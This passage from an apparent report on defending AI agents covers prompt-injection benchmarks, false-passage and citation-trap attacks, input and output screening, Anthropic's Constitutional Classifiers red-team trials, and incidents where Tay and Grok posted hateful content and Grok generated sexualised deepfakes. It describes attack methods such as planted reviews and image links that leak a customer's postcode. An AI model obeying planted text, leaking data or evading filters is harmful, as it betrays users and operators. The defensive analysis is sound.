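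Anthropic calls the rehearsed test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the deployment in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. This is less reassuring for a public service, because a fraudster can open an account at a bank, send that account two-cent payments and study how the assistant replies before targeting anyone else. The bank would see the payments but have little reason to suspect them until it knew what to look for.

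A test can also change while keeping the same name. The Decoder gives Opus 5's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% within fifteen attempts at release, but Anthropic's September document gives 4.8%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and now ran the test with its blocking classifiers switched on. These classifiers can hand a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs and about half of its coding runs. The published rate therefore reflects the combined performance of two models. Anthropic found no sign that the handovers distorted the result, but that comparison included only five successful attacks.

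Developers also make different choices about safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's attacks with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic left out protections aimed specifically at injection. Models that were targets in the original competitions also tend to do worse because people wrote some of the attacks with them in mind, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. The gap between 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra probably reflects a real difference, because Anthropic's choice should have made its own result worse, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

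An attack success rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. For its September browser test, Anthropic reused attacks that had first worked on the older Opus 4.7, and some still succeeded against newer models that had no additional safeguards. A perfect score against reused attacks would show only that those attacks no longer work, and an attacker can write new ones.

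The choice of attacker can change which model looks worst. Jung and colleagues gave four models harmless requests in a simulated world of 30 services and 914 tools, then counted how often the outcome was harmful. They compared three automated ways of building the scenarios, with 250 scenarios for each model.

| Model | TRACE | STAC | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
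| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worst against STAC, and GLM-5.2 did worst against the other two methods. These figures can't be compared with Gray Swan's because injection is only one of twelve causes of harm in the study. An agent might also misuse a tool or share information too widely without being attacked.

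Averages can also hide a weak spot. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists attack success rates in May from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the benchmark's group-chat part, every attack succeeded against all five models, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* (2026). There were only 15 cases, so even a model that failed 82% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of failing them all. But an operator planning to put an agent in a group chat would learn more from those cases than from the overall average.

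An operator can use published figures to rule out weak models if the figures come from the same test run under the same conditions. To estimate its own risk, it needs to test attacks on its own agent, with its own tools and the text that strangers can get the agent to read.

### False information without instructions

Ranking instructions doesn't help when the planted text contains none. Someone could post a false statement on the kettle shop's help forum that refunds are available for ninety days. The agent might repeat this to Priya even if its model followed the hierarchy perfectly.

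In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five agents, all built on 2024 models, in about 11,000 runs. Their software sat between each agent and its tools and altered what the tools returned. In one set of experiments, the agents had to judge whether claims were true after retrieving ten passages, some of which the researchers had replaced with false ones. The researchers calculated the share of verdicts that were wrong, leaving out cases where an agent declined to decide.

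Without false passages, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. One false passage in ten raised this to 40.2%, and three raised it to 55.8%. Five raised it only slightly further, to 57.9%. One misleading comment among ten results can therefore cause much of this increase, so an attacker doesn't need to flood a forum.

Passages in the plain, neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most often, 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a formal, academic style and 36.9% for rumours. This is a problem for any filter that looks for commands or suspicious language. Zhan and colleagues also found that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious (14.5% compared with 6.8%). Those rates appear to correspond to only about ten errors and five errors, so that finding needs a larger test.

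The second set of experiments wasted the agents' effort instead of changing their conclusions. The researchers inserted fake papers into a real citation network so that an agent following references could get stuck in a loop. The agents entered these traps in 59.1% of runs and then spent about 55% of their document requests on fake papers. A support agent could waste money in the same way if help articles kept referring it to one another.

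The agent built on Llama 3 entered only 5.6% of the traps because it rarely used its tools. It retrieved a paper and followed a reference in eight of its 450 runs, and it was caught in seven of those. Such an agent will look safe on many other injection tests, so a low attack success rate means little unless the agent was doing its task.

Newer models are better at resisting false passages but have not improved at avoiding traps. When the researchers repeated the tests with five later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 42.5% of verdicts were wrong when five of the ten passages were false, compared with 58.4% for the original models. The newer agents entered 72.7% of the traps, the same average as the four older agents that used their tools regularly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to mislead, with 26.3% of its verdicts wrong, but it entered 58% of the traps.

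The attacker in these experiments had an advantage over a forum user because the researchers could place a false passage directly among the results, whereas a stranger's comment must first rank highly enough for the agent to retrieve it. Zhan and colleagues consider this easiest where a service accepts contributions from users, and harder where the agent is limited to a closed set of data sources. Their agents also had no second source for checking what they read.

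A shop can give its agent a trusted source for some questions. For example, it can have the agent take refund terms only from the shop's own policy page, even if a forum post contradicts it. The shop can also keep strangers' text from reaching tools that change an account. But no policy page records whether a kettle leaks after six months. The agent has only customer reviews for that, so the most it can honestly tell a shopper is that several customers wrote that the kettle leaks.

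## How well does input screening work?

The kettle shop could have software check Priya's question and the forty reviews before its model reads them. That software might be a few lines of code or a second language model, and the choice affects delay, cost and which kinds of attack get through.

### Six ways to screen

Length and format rules are the cheapest input checks, because ordinary code can count the characters in a message or look for a pattern with no fee and no noticeable delay. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of how the UK government's chatbot works, describes a rule that rejects any question containing what looks like an email address, phone number or bank card number. The rule protects privacy, but it treats sixteen digits in a row as a card number, so a shop that copied it might turn away a customer who pasted in a tracking number. A length limit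 keeps out pasted documents but not short lies, such as a one-sentence false claim about a broken kettle.

A keyword list takes little computation and looks for particular phrases, such as those common in known attacks. David C warns against this approach because attackers can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways. Keyword lists also catch innocent messages, such as one from a customer asking the agent to ignore her previous message because she has found the receipt.

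A trained classifier learns from examples of attacks and harmless text, then scores each new text. The software blocks any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. One example is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which operators can run on their own machines. *jailguard 0.1.2*, the documentation for a competing program, lists Prompt Guard 2's delay as 92 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip. The main expense is the hardware. Classifiers tend to miss attacks that don't resemble their training examples.

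A second language model can act as a judge. It receives the message, often with the recent conversation, and classifies whether someone is trying to manipulate the agent. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the technical notes for the UK government's chatbot, describes a separate model call of this kind that returns "pass" or "fail". A judge can take meaning and context into account, but each call costs the operator money and makes the customer wait. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reports median delays of 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and 7.4 seconds with GPT-5, both released in 2025.

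A judge can also miss attacks that its question doesn't cover. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, asked one judge whether a text was meant to make an agent do something its user had not requested. The judge caught more than 60% of the planted instructions that involved program code, but only 1% of those that changed how the agent answered the user's own question. Liu tried only one wording, so a broader one might have caught more.

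A topic filter checks whether a message falls within the agent's job. In the government chatbot, a language model sorts each message by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer, and chooses how to respond, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). This requires another model call, although a small classifier could do a simpler version. A topic filter might have blocked the requests for computer code that people sent to Chipotle's support agent. It won't stop a dishonest refund request, because refunds are part of the support agent's job.

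Software can mark untrusted text by labeling or altering what strangers write, so the model can tell it apart from the operator's instructions. Marking adds little delay or cost, and because it blocks nothing, it turns no honest customers away. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. But the model can still ignore the marks, and they don't show whether a marked statement is true.

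### Why most alarms can be false

Three measures describe how well a screen works. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are attacks, and it depends on both the screen and how common attacks are.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its screen catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages.

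| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the share of messages that are attacks, then

precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Catching every attack would raise precision only to 9%, because the false alarms would remain. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%. When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms therefore improves precision much more than catching the last few attacks.

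The same formula explains why a screen can look much better in a test than in use. OpenAI tested its judge on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. When the judge used GPT-4.1 mini, the default model, and caught 90% of attacks, 96.8% of its alarms were correct. If only 0.1% of conversations were attacks, only about 3% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

Attacks can also be much more common than 0.1%. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 jailbreak attempts in two trials with about 26,500 questions, a rate of 1.9%. At that rate, the screen in the example would have a precision of about 64%. The service reports that its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts, but it does not explain how it counted them. If it relied on the safeguards to find the attempts, the count would leave out any they missed.

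### Blocking, asking again or calling a person

If the operator in the example blocks every flagged message, it blocks eleven harmless messages for each attack. That may be acceptable if the customer can easily try another way, but not if the agent is the only way to reach a pharmacy.

Having a person review every alarm would be fairer, but at one minute each, 10,890 alarms a day would take about 180 hours, or the full working day of 23 people. The reviewers would also see eleven harmless messages for every attack, so they might start approving messages without much thought.

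The agent can instead ask the customer to explain or rephrase. The government chatbot started doing this for ambiguous questions after its first trial left some users without an answer. Asking suits honest customers, who usually have a simple explanation, but it also gives an attacker another attempt and a hint that the first one was flagged.

The operator can choose among these responses based on what the customer wants. The agent can answer a flagged question about opening hours, since little can go wrong. When a customer asks for a refund in a flagged message, the software can hold the payment for a person to review. If 2% of flagged messages involve refunds, one person could check them all in under four hours.

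A slower second check can also reduce the number of alarms. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how the company uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower reasoning model should examine. Suppose the second check in the example confirms 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 810 attacks and about 500 harmless messages, so precision rises from 8% to 62%. The second check examines only about 1% of the traffic, but it misses 90 attacks that the first check caught. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

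### Classifiers in front of real tasks

Liu tested fifteen classifiers on the text that agents read from their tools. The sources included τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, and AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks. To get text that was certainly harmless, Liu ran each task's correct tool calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Liu then planted attacks in the data and repeated the same calls to see exactly which results the attacks had changed.

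The table counts an honest task as stopped if the classifier, at its standard threshold, raises even one false alarm. The detection rates instead use a threshold that gives 1% false positives. The last column comes from BIPIA, a collection of attacks planted in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Classifier | Honest τ-bench tasks stopped | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
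|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.6% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.0% | 90.8% | 73.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 20.9% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 67.7% | 15.2% | 72.2% | 4.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

PIGuard scored 95.1% on BIPIA but would be a poor screen for an agent like those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples, though not on the attacks used in this test. PIGuard also gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated" the highest possible danger score. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent tests, probably because its developers had trained it on similar-looking tool results, though not on any of the attacks in those tests.

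False alarms were more predictable. Classifiers that raised many on one agent test generally raised many on the other, but their false alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict their rates on the agent tests. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of τ-bench's tool results. An operator can easily measure the false alarm rate before launch by running the classifier over its own agent's harmless tool results.

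Liu's detection rates are upper limits, because the attacks were fixed in advance and not adjusted to beat a particular classifier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve recently published defences against attacks that adapted to them and found all twelve vulnerable.

### Attacks that alter facts instead of giving orders

Most injection screens look for instructions, but an attacker can also plant false information that the model mistakes for part of a trusted record. Suppose the kettle shop tells its agent to act only on delivery notes from the warehouse. A stranger might write a note that the model mistakes for one from the warehouse. The agent would still be doing its assigned job, but it would be wrong about who wrote the note.

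*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) tested existing defences on an agent built on GPT-5.2 as it worked through 96 AgentDojo tasks. The tests used 935 existing attacks that gave the agent instructions and 108 new ones, written for the study, that altered data the agent trusted, such as a message's sender.

Without any added defence, 0.2% of the instruction attacks and 49.1% of the data attacks succeeded against the agent. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks (34.9%) and none of the 108 data attacks. Its detection rate for instruction attacks is about half what Liu measured on AgentDojo, but the two studies used different attacks and data formats, and Liu's threshold was probably more lenient.

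| Defence | What it does | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens what the agent reads | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the actions before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds unpredictable labels to the parts of each record | 28.7% |
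| CaMeL without policies | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses tools | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Tracks indirect influence too | 0.0% |

AlignmentCheck did little better than no defence because the agent's actions fit the request. It sent 14 of the 108 attacks to a person for review but gave the right reason for only one, so most of its warnings would have misdirected the reviewer.

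Only CaMeL in strict mode stopped every attack. With no attacks under way, the agent completed 36.5% of its tasks with this defence, compared with 86.5% with no defence. Progent and the randomised field names kept completion above 80% but let more than a fifth of the attacks through. CaMeL's normal mode did poorly partly because of a programming error, which Choi and colleagues reported to CaMeL's developers.

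The 108 attacks show that how well a screen handles malicious instructions doesn't predict how well it will handle altered facts. They can't show how common such data attacks are in practice.

### Honest messages that look like attacks

Input screens often flag few ordinary questions by mistake. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found false positive rates from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service on one set of harmless prompts. But these errors fall mostly on people whose messages resemble attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on harmless prompts that contained words typical of injection attacks. One screen, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, although several other screens flagged almost none.

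Technical language also causes false alarms. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless documents an agent retrieved, mostly because they contained wording that looked like instructions. A shop's agent would have the same problem with a manual containing instructions to reset the kettle and ignore the warning light.

Long documents can make a good screen unusable. Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms on Liu's tool results, but *LongPIBench* (2026) found that it flagged 41% of harmless CVs, 75% of harmless research papers and 95% of harmless emails. This may be because Prompt Guard reads long text in segments, so a longer document gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Several other detectors in the study flagged every harmless paper, and two flagged no attacks.

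### Screening a conversation instead of a message

A screen that reads each message separately may miss a request that an attacker has spread over several harmless-looking messages. It is also more likely to flag honest customers by mistake the more messages they send. With a 1% false positive rate per message and independent errors, someone who sends twenty messages has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

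*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) gives the whole conversation a safety score, updates it every turn, and ends the conversation if the score falls to a threshold. One version updates the score before the agent replies, and another updates it after considering the question and answer together.

To set the threshold, the operator collects n conversations in which people attacked the agent and marks where each became dangerous. To stop a share γ of attacks, the operator picks the most lenient threshold that would have ended at least γ(n + 1) of those conversations in time. With 99 conversations and a target of 95%, that means stopping 95 of them. The screen then has at least a 95% chance of stopping the next attack in time, whatever model the agent uses.

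This guarantee is useful, but it holds only if the next attack comes from the same mix as the examples, and attackers who have learned how the screen behaves may change their methods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't protect honest customers from being refused, since a screen that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. They reduced false refusals by combining existing classifiers with a measure of how unusual a conversation is.

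Other conversation screens have wrongly flagged many honest users. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set one detector's threshold to catch 90% of attacks in its own test. The detector then wrongly flagged 12% or 20% of about 1,000 ordinary conversations, depending on which version of the test was used to set the threshold. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a threshold tuned on artificial conversations wrongly flagged 90.85% of real ones. Real conversations contain role-play, technical instructions and odd formatting that artificial ones often lack, so an operator needs to set the threshold using its own customers' conversations.

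### Other languages, images and speech

Screens tend to work best in English. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages to see whether they could tell hateful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Even the more capable systems were little better than chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

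A low false positive rate can hide this problem. A screen that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it, which looks fair to honest speakers but leaves them unprotected. Sabadin and colleagues also found one system that made both kinds of error most often in the same language. Their test covered hate speech, so it is only indirect evidence about injection screens. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual screen with training examples added to keep it from treating non-Latin writing as a sign of danger in itself.

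The pattern is less consistent for the language models behind the screens. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. An operator can't predict from English results how a conversation in Polish or Arabic will go, so it has to test both the screen and the model in its customers' languages.

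Pictures need screening too. If a customer sends a photograph of a broken kettle, a screen that checks only the typed message will miss any writing in the picture. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a screen that checks text and images together. The screen wrongly flagged 40 of 218 harmless inputs (18%) whose wording sounded dangerous, and the screens it was compared with did worse.

On a phone line, the software often converts speech to text, so a text screen checks only the transcript. A misheard word may trigger a false alarm or hide an attack. If the model takes audio directly, the operator has to make a transcript for the screen or use a screen that can process audio. Delay also matters more on a call, because a screen that takes seven seconds leaves the caller waiting in silence.

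### A cheap first layer, or false confidence

The main argument for screening is that a classifier can stop some attacks in a fraction of a second, without any change to the agent, because many attackers reuse methods they have seen elsewhere. OpenAI tells developers that its own screens are not foolproof but are "an effective first wave of protection". The Frontier Model Forum warns against relying on detection alone but recommends classifiers as a complement to fixed limits.

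OpenAI is less optimistic about screening against skilled attackers. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the deceptions used on people, and that input classifiers usually miss them. Spotting such an attack is as hard as spotting a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context needed to check it. The two positions are compatible if screens stop crude attacks and miss sophisticated ones, but then the detection rate overstates the benefit, because the missed attacks are the most effective.

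A screen's value depends on how many attacks it catches that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose one attack in 1,000 succeeds against a model with no screen. If a screen catches 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded, the success rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. If it catches 90% of all attacks but only 10% of those that would have succeeded, the rate drops only to 0.09%. Choi and colleagues' results are closer to the second case. Without a screen, GPT-5.2 followed only about two of the 935 instruction attacks, so nearly all of the 326 that Prompt Guard 2 flagged would have failed anyway.

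Flagging a failed attack still has some value if the operator can see the flags, because they show who is attacking and how. Guru's *Setting Up AI Guardrails*, the help page for a workplace AI product, says that administrators can't view a log of blocked messages. It also says that when the jailbreak detection service is down, the product processes every message as if it were safe. This lets honest users keep working during a fault, but an operator who gave the agent wider permissions because of the screening would be running it with those permissions and no screening until the service came back.

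## What can output moderation catch?

Output moderation checks the model's reply, which an attacker controls less than the message that an input screen checks. People who wanted free programming help from Chipotle's support agent could word the request in many ways, but the reply had to contain code to be useful. A restaurant's support agent doesn't need to send customers code, so a filter could have blocked those replies without analysing the requests.

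An attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer, but this tends to make the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attacks that disguised the exchange. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Since the drop in accuracy varied so much, a better disguise might reduce it.

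Some attacks leave nothing in the agent's output for moderation to detect. If a customer lies about a broken kettle, the agent confirms the £32 refund in the same words an honest customer would get.

### Checking a reply before the customer sees it

A harm classifier sorts replies by whether they contain things like threats, sexual content or instructions for making weapons. It could easily have caught the swearing of DPD's chatbot, but it would have missed Air Canada's false promise, because the promise was polite and its only fault was being untrue.

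To catch a promise that contradicts company policy, the software has to compare the two. Ordinary code can do this if the promise is a number in a known place, such as a price or a discount. In free text, a second model has to pick out the promise and find the rule that applies, and it can get either step wrong. It is safer to let the agent choose the topic and have the software insert the approved wording. With this design, Air Canada's chatbot could have recognised a question about bereavement fares and shown the airline's actual rule.

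Code can find bank card and phone numbers by their format and blank them out, but names and medical details have no fixed pattern, so a model has to look for them. When the agent Jarvis forwarded its owner's emails, a format rule could have removed the Social Security number but would probably have left the medical information. What to remove also depends on who is reading. A customer may see her own delivery address but nobody else's, so the check should use the account attached to her session.

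Links and images need a separate check because a web address can carry data. Suppose a planted review gets the kettle shop's agent to end its reply with a picture whose address contains Priya's postcode. Her browser requests the picture without a click, and whoever runs the server receives the postcode. The shop can prevent this by displaying images and links only from approved sites. The Frontier Model Forum describes a looser rule for agents that open web pages themselves, under which they can't automatically fetch an address that isn't already publicly indexed. An address made up to carry Priya's postcode would be new, so the agent wouldn't fetch it automatically. The rule doesn't protect against deceptive pages that are already indexed.

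All these checks are harder when the customer sees the reply while the model is still writing it. The customer may read something harmful before the software checks the finished text, but holding back the whole reply makes the customer wait. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back a 300-token reply delays it by six seconds, while checking and releasing it 50 tokens at a time delays the start by only about one second. The software can then stop a reply partway through, but it can't take back what it has released, which a caller on a phone line will already have heard.

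Both the classifier and the mechanism that stops flagged replies need testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which one attacker seemed to have beaten the system completely. The classifier had flagged the replies, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

That trial tested filters that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what the filters should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of household chemicals but blocks advice on acquiring restricted ones. Anthropic turned the list into filters in four steps:

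1. A model without safety training wrote questions for each category, then harmless and harmful answers to them.
2. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. Another model invented new attacks to add to the collection.
4. Anthropic trained one language model to classify questions and another to classify replies, adding ordinary harmless text so that they would raise fewer false alarms.

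The reply classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If pₜ is its estimate after token t, the score by the end of training is the highest estimate so far:

sₜ = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

The software stops the reply when this score passes a threshold. Using the maximum matches this behavior, because a harmless later sentence can't undo the stop.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, and none described a method that got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

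This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many refusals for any company to use it. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, but it covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with automated attacks instead of people, and it blocked over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The good results in the trial with people and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems.

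### Judging the question and answer together

The 2025 design was weak because one classifier checked only the question and the other only the reply. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking material so that the first classifier missed it. They could also get the model to replace dangerous terms with innocent ones, so the reply made sense only to someone who had read the question.

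Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question first and then judges each part of the reply in that context. This worked better but took 50% more computation. They reduced the computation by first checking every exchange with a linear probe, which needs much less. The probe is a simple formula that estimates harm from the internal activity the model already produces while writing the reply. Many harmful replies begin innocently, so the training gives little weight to words that the probe considers harmless. The system also averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines both scores.

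In the table, a serious breach is a single method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost of the filters (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: question and reply judged separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
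| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The evidence for the fall in cost is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in robustness. The last row is based on one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The testers also faced different questions and rewards in some of the trials.

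No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. No one found one for the system in the third row during its official trial either, but experts outside that trial later found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and a lot of effort. A longer attack might reveal similar flaws in the final system.

For a shop, the method is more useful than the weapons filters. An operator could write its own list, with entries such as "explains the refund policy" and "promises a refund the policy excludes", and generate training examples from it. Anthropic's results don't show how well such a filter would work, because a promise of an excluded refund is more like ordinary conversation than a weapons recipe is.

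### The arithmetic of layers

In the 2025 study, 14% of a sample of attacks from the trial succeeded against Anthropic's safety-trained model alone. Adding the question classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the reply classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The reply classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Operators often expect more than this from a second filter because they multiply the error rates, so that two filters which each miss 10% of harmful replies would together miss only 1%. As with the shopkeeping agent Claudius and its supervisor, that holds only if the errors are independent. In general, if each filter misses a share m and the correlation between their errors is r, the share that gets past both is

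m² + r·m(1 − m)

With m = 10%, the result depends heavily on r.

| Correlation between the filters' errors | Harmful replies that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0% |

Filters built on similar models tend to have correlated errors. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 attacks, using a probe and two language models trained for the same job. The two language models' scores were more closely correlated with each other than the larger model's scores were with the probe's. Pairing the language models improved protection only modestly. Pairing the larger one with the probe worked much better, although the probe had learned from the same kind of examples.

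A shop can combine different kinds of checks, such as a harm classifier, a price comparison in ordinary code and a list of approved links. It can also run two filters on the same known attacks and count how many get past both.

A second filter also adds false alarms. If either filter can block a reply and each wrongly flags 1% of replies to honest customers, together they block up to 2% of those replies. When attacks are rare, most alarms may already be false, so a second filter that catches mostly the same attacks as the first can do more harm than good.

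### Agents that publish to everyone

In a private chat, a harmful reply usually reaches only the person who asked for it. An agent on a social network can insult or humiliate people who never spoke to it, in front of a large audience. But a public post can wait a few seconds for a check without anybody noticing.

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and sexual messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft took it offline within a day, blamed a coordinated attack and admitted that it had overlooked this kind of abuse.

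Nine years later, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in a similar way. Its account on X (formerly Twitter) answers people who mention it in public posts. On 8 July 2025 the account praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and announced that it was now blocking hate speech before Grok could post it.

Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. In a fuller explanation, xAI blamed a software update that restored old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people, so it echoed extremists. Both explanations could be true, because the instructions made Grok easier to lead. Whatever the cause, a check on the finished post could have caught open praise of Hitler.

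### Grok's images of real people

The next failure involved Grok's image editing. The fullest account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which examines whether X and xAI followed Canada's privacy law for businesses. Grok's public account had been able to edit images since about April 2025. In July, xAI gave it a new model that better preserved a person's face. On 23 and 24 December, X added a button that let users send any image on the network, including other people's photographs, to Grok for editing.

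Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. If they asked Grok's account in a public thread, the resulting image was public by default. xAI and X say they learned of this on 28 December and began investigating.

News reports put the total at 1.8 million sexualised images from 29 December to early January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million by 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Canadian regulator adopted none of these figures but noted that the companies did not deny that such images existed.

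According to the companies, "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards by using innocent-sounding words in their requests. This explains how a filter on requests could fail, but not why the pictures got out, because an image classifier can detect a nearly naked person without using the request. It can't detect whether that person agreed to the picture, and it can't always detect whether they are an adult, so an operator that lets strangers edit photographs would need to block all sexualised edits of real people.

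Mullick (2026) reports in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* that X first limited image editing to paying users in January 2026, then restricted edits that showed real people in revealing contexts and added proactive monitoring. The first step meant fewer people could misuse the tool, but it did not in itself make any picture safer.

The research group AI Forensics found that over half of a sample of Grok's images from late December showed people in minimal clothing, compared with close to 10% in mid-January. The fall suggests that something worked, although the share of such images could fall without their number falling. Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

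Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, reported in June that xAI and X had broken the law by using people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images) without valid consent. The companies had argued that users were mainly responsible for what they generated. Dufresne rejected this because the companies had built the image tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, they finished their privacy assessment of the tool only in March 2026, eight months after its launch.

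Dufresne accepted that the companies now had several layers of safeguards, but said they had not shown that these worked. He recommended suspending the tool until they could show this. The companies refused, and he had no power to force them, as he explained in BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). They promised quarterly reports and independent audits, according to his office's news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

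Ofcom, the British regulator, has not yet reached a finding. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case, opened on 12 January, was still under way in October and had been narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But it decided in February that xAI, the company that developed Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert.

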